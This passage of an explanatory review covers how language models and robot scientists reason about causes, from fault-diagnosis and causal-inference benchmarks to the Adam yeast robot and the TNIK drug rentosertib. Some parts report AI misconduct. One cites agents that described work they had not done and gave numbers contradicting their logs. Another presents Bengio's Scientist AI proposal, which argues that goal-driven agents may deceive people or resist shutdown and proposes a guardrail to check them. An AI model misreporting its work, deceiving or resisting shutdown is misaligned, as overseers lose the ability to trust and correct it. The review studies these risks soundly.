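| Two candidate faults, and what each predicts for every experiment | 88% to 100% |
| The two candidate faults only | 51% to 74% |
| None | 37% to 77% |

Models could find the decisive result among about 22 experiments when they were given the predictions. Without the predictions, the weakest model did no better than chance at choosing between the two candidates. The results in the bottom row are more impressive than they look, because guessing among about 40 possible faults would almost always fail. Some models evidently had a way to find the fault without comparing two sets of predictions.

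Two features of the study probably make the models look worse than they are. Answers to these questions were limited to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, which is little room to work out what two faults predict for 22 experiments. The 91% figure also includes any session in which a result ruled out at least one rival, but organisms with rivals had 2.3 on average, so some agents may have eliminated one wrong fault and chosen another. Still, the records must contain enough evidence to score above 30%, because the best model reached 77% from them without help.

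Agents that both raised and lowered the faulty component's activity diagnosed it correctly 71% of the time, compared with 4% for agents that tested it in only one direction. Testing both ways may make the cause easier to recognise, or agents may do it mainly when they already suspect the right component.

Models also drew conclusions from uninformative results. When two possible faults would produce almost the same reading, the models called the result uninformative in only 30% to 53% of cases, and usually picked the fault whose predicted reading was slightly closer to the actual one.

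### What the agents wrote down

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, April 2026) studied the written reasoning of agents in eight kinds of scientific task. In one, the agent identifies unknown metal ions by adding chemicals to a simulated solution. In another, it follows a known procedure to simulate a material. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled each step in a sample of the agents' reasoning as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement, an update or a commitment.

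In 68% of the traces, the agent obtained a result but did not use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. In only 26% did it revise a belief because evidence had refuted it, and in 7% several independent tests addressed the same hypothesis. Human experts agreed with about 96% of the labels in a check of 25 traces, so mislabelling is unlikely to explain these percentages.

These figures are harder to interpret as failures. An agent whose first hypothesis is correct has nothing to revise, so the 26% does not mean that agents ignored refutations in the other 74%. Agents ignored evidence most often on tasks that mainly require following a procedure (82% of traces), where an unused result may do little harm. But the rate was 60% even on tasks that depend on testing hypotheses, such as identifying the ions. Written reasoning may also leave out considerations that influenced the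 model.

Ríos-García and colleagues compared two designs for the software that formats a model's prompts and runs its tools. Of the variation in success that their statistical analysis could explain, the software accounted for only 1.5%, while the models' reasoning ability, measured with separate questions, accounted for 41.4%. They conclude that developers will have to change how they train the models. However, both software designs were simple loops, and neither calculated the predictions of rival hypotheses for the model.

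### Working out what a hypothesis predicts

To use Bayes' rule, a reasoner needs to know how probable each hypothesis makes the data. Filbry and colleagues gave models the information needed to calculate this, and those that could reason or run code did very well. Gogleva and colleagues supplied it in one test and withheld it in another, where accuracy was lower. The agents that Ríos-García and colleagues studied usually had to think of the hypotheses as well. These findings suggest that working out what a hypothesis predicts is harder for models than weighing the results.

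The studies do not prove this, because they used different tasks and mostly different models. GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, is the only model tested in two of them, and none tested the strongest models of late 2026. A good next experiment would let agents write code that simulates Gogleva's organisms under each suspected fault. But code may not be enough, since the newer agents in ACED could write it and still failed to explain many of their successful repairs.

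### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, wants to build an AI system around this kind of reasoning. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that AI agents trained to pursue goals may learn to deceive people or resist being shut down, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal. They propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another answers questions by averaging over them:

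P(answer | question, data) = the sum over theories of P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data).

After the experiment on five cells, a system that averages over both graphs would estimate the probability that switching X on activates Y as 0.72 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.5, or about 72%. A system that adopted only the more probable graph would estimate 80%.

Bengio and colleagues want scientists to use the system for research, including research on building more capable AI safely. They also want it to act as a guardrail that checks other AI systems' proposed actions. Averaging risk across theories makes the guardrail cautious. Suppose theories with a combined probability of 95% imply that an action is harmless, and theories with the other 5% imply a 40% chance of disaster. The overall risk is 2%, so a guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the action, even though the leading theories imply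 that it is harmless.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives the latest version of the design. Most text in the training data enters as a record that somebody made a claim, and the system must estimate separately whether the claim is true. This is meant to stop it from simply imitating what people say. Training rewards the system for explaining a fixed set of data and never for what happens after someone acts on its predictions. A separate program withholds an answer if the system predicts that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

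The safety argument is that causing a serious disaster would require many false predictions that fit together, and that training gives the system no push towards them. Bengio and colleagues express this as a bound:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

Among predictors with randomly chosen settings, R is the largest share that are dangerous at any level of training error. C is the largest factor by which training could raise that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Nobody has measured either number, so the argument depends on the reasons for thinking that both are small, which are plausible but not proved.

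The bound covers only hidden goals that arise inside the predictor. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop the system, notes in its announcement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the bound alone does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. The bound also measures harm by what the available data imply, so the guardrail could miss a danger that the data do not reveal.

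### Objections to Scientist AI

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a system cannot learn the correct causal model unless it acts or starts with causal assumptions. The untreated cells illustrate the problem. But the training data can include experiments that other people have run, and the system can recommend that scientists run the experiment with the highest expected information gain. A commenter adds that some causal assumptions are easy to obtain, such as that causes precede their effects. The post also argues that labs whose systems experiment freely would learn faster, which is harder to answer.

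Predictions can also change what they predict. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a founder who asks a system how likely her company is to succeed, and whose investors will read the answer. The investors withdraw if the system gives 10% and invest if it gives 90%, so either answer would turn out to be accurate. The system therefore has to choose between them, and a capable system might learn to choose the answer that leads to the outcome it prefers. Bengio and colleagues would leave the choice to separate code with rules that people can inspect.

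Heitzig would instead have the system report the smallest range of probabilities that stays correct whichever part of it the reader acts on. Suppose the company's chance would be 30% if the system gave no answer. Announcing 30% would worry investors and lower the chance, and announcing each new figure would lower it again until it settled at 10%. The system would then report 10% to 30%. This method leaves the system no choice about what to report, but the founder would not learn that an answer of 90% would also have come true. Heitzig also describes a wider range that includes such answers, though it would be less useful to the founder.

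Another worry is that the system might have knowledge its answers do not reveal, the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Scientist AI avoids one cause of this because it is not trained to win people's approval. It also has to state the intermediate claims behind its longer arguments, and training penalises it for assigning inconsistent probabilities to claims. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that these measures do not fully solve the problem, since a neural network could hold beliefs it cannot put into words. The system would also have to work out what its theories predict, which the models in Gogleva's study struggled to do.

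Companies may not want the design even if it works. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that economic pressure to reduce human oversight will favour autonomous agents. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that Bengio now believes the predictor can be turned into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics reply that the design may be less sound in practice and arrive too late to matter. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026).

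## Machine-made causal claims checked against real data and trials

Scientist AI is still a design, but before 2010 a robot was already forming causal hypotheses and testing them in a laboratory. The robot could handle only one narrow kind of question, so people could check its claims fairly easily.

### A robot that studied yeast

Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. Biologists knew that yeast contains certain enzymes but not which genes carry the instructions for making them. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues built a system called Adam at Aberystwyth University to find these genes (*Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, 2010). Adam had robot arms, incubators, instruments for measuring growth, and software that chose the experiments.

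Adam used an explicit model of yeast metabolism, a set of logical statements about which genes make which enzymes and which reactions those enzymes drive. To fill a gap in the model, it took four steps:

1. It looked up the genes that make the enzyme in other organisms.
2. It searched the yeast genome for similar genes and treated each match as a hypothesis, for example that gene YER152C makes enzyme 2.6.1.39.
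3. It worked out from the model which nutrients should affect the growth of yeast that lacks the gene.
4. It grew that strain and ordinary yeast, each with and without the nutrient.

The fourth step separates the effect of the missing gene from the nutrient's general effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that the nutrient raises the growth rate of ordinary yeast from 100 to 102 and that of the strain without the gene from 90 to 99. The strain without the gene gains (99 − 90) − (102 − 100) = 7 units more than ordinary yeast, which suggests that the strain could not make enough of some substance by itself.

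The University of Cambridge's *Rusty C3PO* reports that biologists there helped build Adam's model of metabolism and designed the basic format of its experiments. Adam chose the genes, enzymes and nutrients, but it could not add a new kind of cause to the model.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of the hypotheses. *The Automation of Science* (2009), the original report, says that the researchers confirmed Adam's conclusions through manual experiments. Sparkes and colleagues specify that manual experiments verified three conclusions and that a search of published work found evidence for six more. The published evidence makes it more likely that Adam was right about those six, but also means they were not entirely new.

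One of Adam's conclusions was probably wrong. After tests with 11 nutrients, it concluded that gene YIL033C makes a glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine. The gene is now known to make part of a protein that regulates metabolism, and this regulation could produce the same growth pattern. Adam's model did not include this kind of regulation, so no result could have led it to that explanation. Bayes' rule likewise cannot identify the true graph if it is missing from the list of candidates.

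### A protein and a drug

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis is a scarring of the lungs that kills half of untreated patients within two to three years. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how software from Insilico Medicine proposed the protein TNIK as a target for treatment. The software combined gene activity in patients' tissue, networks of known interactions, and text from papers, grant applications and clinical trials. The researchers limited the search to kinases, proteins that switch other proteins on or off, and filtered the results for novelty and suitability as drug targets. TNIK ranked first. Earlier work had linked it to several processes involved in scarring, but nobody had studied it as a target in this disease.

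The company had tested its software by training it on data from before a certain date and checking whether it predicted which proteins drug companies later pursued. This test measures how well the software predicts the industry's interest, and the industry had already pursued several targets for this disease without success. The ranking therefore justified experiments on TNIK but was only weak evidence that TNIK causes scarring.

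A second program generated molecules that might block TNIK. Chemists made and tested the promising ones, and the result was the drug rentosertib. We need different evidence for the claim that TNIK contributes to scarring and for the claim that rentosertib helps patients, because the drug also blocks other proteins. It acts most strongly on TNIK, but at somewhat higher concentrations it inhibits several other kinases involved in scarring. One is a receptor for TGF-β, a signal that drives scar formation. The drug could therefore work along two paths:

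rentosertib → TNIK → scarring

rentosertib → TGF-β receptor → scarring

If only the second path were real, the drug could still work. Experiments without rentosertib provide better evidence about TNIK. Ren and colleagues silenced the TNIK gene in lung cells, which reversed some of the changes that TGF-β produces. *TRAF2 regulates the progression of pulmonary fibrosis through β-catenin-Snail signaling pathway* reports that a different TNIK blocker, KY05009, reduced lung scarring in mice exposed to radiation. KY05009 may also affect other proteins, but two different drugs are less likely to share the same path that bypasses TNIK. Neither experiment shows that TNIK matters in patients.

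The claim about the drug has passed an early test in people. After a safety trial in 78 healthy volunteers, a phase 2a trial, published in 2025, randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that the four groups were of equal size and that patients continued their usual medicines. The trial's purpose was to assess safety, and the drug was well tolerated, with rare cases of liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium. The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the volume of air a patient can breathe out after a full breath. According to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, this volume rose by 98.4 mL in patients who took 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in those on placebo.

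The difference of about 119 mL is encouraging but uncertain, because each group had only about 18 patients. If patients' changes have a standard deviation of 180 mL, an assumed but plausible figure, the standard error of the difference is

180 × √(1/18 + 1/18) = 60 mL,

and the 95% interval runs from about zero to almost 240 mL. Singling out one of three doses also gives chance more opportunities to produce a good result. Twelve weeks is too short to tell whether patients live longer.

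*Cardiovascular complications in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis and the emerging concept* describes blocking TNIK as a treatment still under investigation. A larger and longer trial would be a stronger check, but it would test rentosertib rather than TNIK's role in scarring. If the trial failed, TNIK might still cause scarring, since treatment could have started too late or at too low a dose. If it succeeded, the software would have contributed to one effective drug. To learn how good the software is at finding causes, we would also need to know how many of its other proposals failed.

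### Repeating published studies

Many causal claims come from existing records, and several tests now measure how well language models analyse such records from start to finish. *CauSciBench* (Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 300 questions from published studies, textbooks and simulations. A model receives a question, a data set and a description, and must choose a method and variables before it calculates the effect.

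One question is how education affects earnings. People who stay in education longer may differ in ability or family background, so the original study used living near a college as an instrument, much as the Welsh study used eligibility for the vaccine. It estimated that each extra year of education raises wages by about 14%. A model that simply fits a regression of wages on education would not account for such differences.

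The table gives scores on the questions from published studies. The first column is an F1 score for the choice of method, and the others are percentages.

| Model | Method | Treatment | Outcome | Control variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 18 | 84 | 93 | 49 |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 78 | 95 | 49 |
| GPT-5-mini | 54 | 79 | 95 | 55 |
| o3 | 65 | 83 | 95 | 52 |

The models tested, all now old, could usually identify the treatment and outcome variables, but they chose the right controls only about half the time and often defaulted to ordinary regression. GPT-5-mini's average score for choosing a method was 82 on both textbook and simulated questions, but such scores are a poor guide to performance on real studies.

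CauSciBench compares each estimate with a published analysis, which may itself be wrong or imprecise. It accepts an estimate only if it is within 5% of the published value, but in the education study the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 26% a year. A sound analysis that made slightly different choices could therefore be marked wrong.

*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tested the newer GPT-5.3 on 174 questions from 73 papers and three textbooks. The model identified the right general strategy in 81% of cases but got every part of the design right in only 38%. The most common error, in 42 cases, was leaving out necessary control variables. In 10 cases, the model adjusted for a variable it should have left out, such as an effect of the treatment.

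The 38% makes GPT-5.3 look worse than it was. In 28 cases it used the wrong technical name for the kind of average effect that a regression discontinuity measures. Accepting those answers would raise the figure to 54% if they contained no other mistakes. In another 24 cases, all from one data set about home visits to premature babies, it classified an observational comparison as a randomised trial. The original programme was a randomised trial, but the version of the data that researchers use for such tests omits some of the treated children, so the groups are no longer comparable. The model may have drawn on descriptions of the original study in its training data.

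Despite these errors, 83% of its estimates fell inside the reference analysis's 95% interval. The median error was 13.5% overall but 50% for questions that required an instrument. For one of these questions, the original study estimated how having sisters affects men's attitudes to women's rights, and used the sex of the next-younger sibling as an instrument because it is close to random. GPT-5.3 tried to adjust for confounders instead of using the instrument.

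### Code that runs and gives the wrong answer

A published study rarely provides a single correct answer to check a program against. *CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) therefore used generated data sets and calculated a reference estimate for each. Of 426 analyses that ran without an error message, 66 (15.5%) failed the check. In 40 of these, the estimate differed from the reference by more than 50%, and the other 26 gave no usable estimate. With a tolerance of 10% instead of 50%, 27% failed.

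Checking with a second model may not catch such mistakes. On one early task, models from two companies both returned 5.075, when the reference estimate was 1.428, because both had fitted the curve to a truncated range of data.

In another experiment, nine models read about a real study and committed to a design before analysing simulated data with the same structure. They recovered both the estimate and its standard error in 15% of attempts. When Zhang and colleagues gave them the reference design and details such as how to calculate the standard error, the success rate rose to 51.5%.

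*Causal AI Scientist* (2026) presents a tool meant to reduce such errors. A language model reads the description of the data and works through a decision tree to select a method. The tool then tests whether the data fit the method's assumptions, and can choose another method if they don't. On CauSciBench it had the best average across several families of models, though some leading models did better with a different prompt. Some researchers helped create both the tool and the benchmark, so a test by another group would be more convincing. The tool also can't confirm every assumption from data. For example, data can show that people near a college get more education, but not that living near one affects wages only through education.

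### Knowing when the data cannot answer

Sometimes the data do not determine an effect, and an analyst has to say so. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests this with invented stories and data from hidden causal models, so responses are checked against calculated answers. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and an unmeasured soil property affects both irrigation and erosion.

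The subsidy is an instrument, but it reveals the effect only on farms that irrigate because of it. Suppose these are 40% of farms and irrigation increases their erosion by 5 tonnes per hectare. The average effect across all farms is then

0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (effect on the other farms).

Irrigation's average effect over all farms is 2 tonnes if it has no effect on the other farms and 8 tonnes if it adds 10 tonnes there. An agent asked for this average should therefore decline to give one.

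All 12 agents in the study could work out the causal graph from the story almost perfectly. Their most common reasoning error was to claim that the data determined an effect when the data did not. They usually made this error because the story contained an instrument. The table shows the share of yes-or-no tasks that some of the agents passed, including decisions about whether to decline.

| Agent | Realistic exam | Hard exam |
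|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79% | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74% | 84% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59% | 47% |

Fable's lower score on the realistic exam partly reflects safety refusals. Leban and colleagues removed stories that triggered them from the hard exam.

GPT-6 Astra was the best at deciding what the data could answer, but it came fourth overall on the hard exam because its uncertainty intervals were poor. Intervals were every agent's weakest point. Their 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time, and in three-quarters of the misses the interval was in roughly the right place but too narrow.

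Agents also overstate what they have done. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, using criteria set by scientists. None of the 135 submissions met all the criteria, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, but it was also the judge. These were computational projects in physics, chemistry and related fields, so they provide little evidence about causal analysis. But the agents that ignored evidence in simulated laboratories had a similar weakness, and anyone who relies on an agent's causal analysis should check its report against its code and logs.

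### Estimators evolved by language models

A language model can also write new methods for other people to use. Wang, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *InferenceEvolve*, started with a simple program for estimating effects and had language models rewrite it up to 100 times. The system scored each version on simulated data sets with known effects and used the better versions as starting points for further changes. Wang and colleagues then tested the final program on data sets not used in the search.

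One dataset came from a 2022 competition to estimate how a health policy affected monthly spending per patient. The competition drew 58 human entries. The table shows the root mean squared error and how often a 90% interval contained the true effect.

| | Error | Intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's first attempt | 33.1 | 40% |
| Median of 58 human entries | 23.2 | 57% |
| Median of 12 evolved programs | 18.8 | 84% |

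The best evolved program had an error of 14.4, lower than 51 of the human entries. Humans were overconfident too, and the typical human entry's 90% intervals missed the true value 43% of the time.

The comparison gives the evolved programs an advantage, because the search could use the true effects in 30 of the competition's data sets, while the human entrants submitted their estimates without seeing any true effects. A fairer comparison uses a version of the search that had no access to the true effects and scored programs against estimates calculated from the observed data. Its programs had an average error of 19.7 on the competition data, still better than the median human entry.

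On another benchmark, all of that version's programs were less accurate than causal forests, a standard method that averages many decision trees. That version also cannot remove hidden confounding. The estimates it used as a substitute for the truth are reliable only if the data contain the important confounders or, in the health-policy data, if spending would have followed similar trends without the policy. When those assumptions fail, a program can score well by reproducing the bias in the estimates. Wang and colleagues warn that success on simulated data does not guarantee success in real studies. Nobody has yet compared these evolved programs with the results of later randomised trials.
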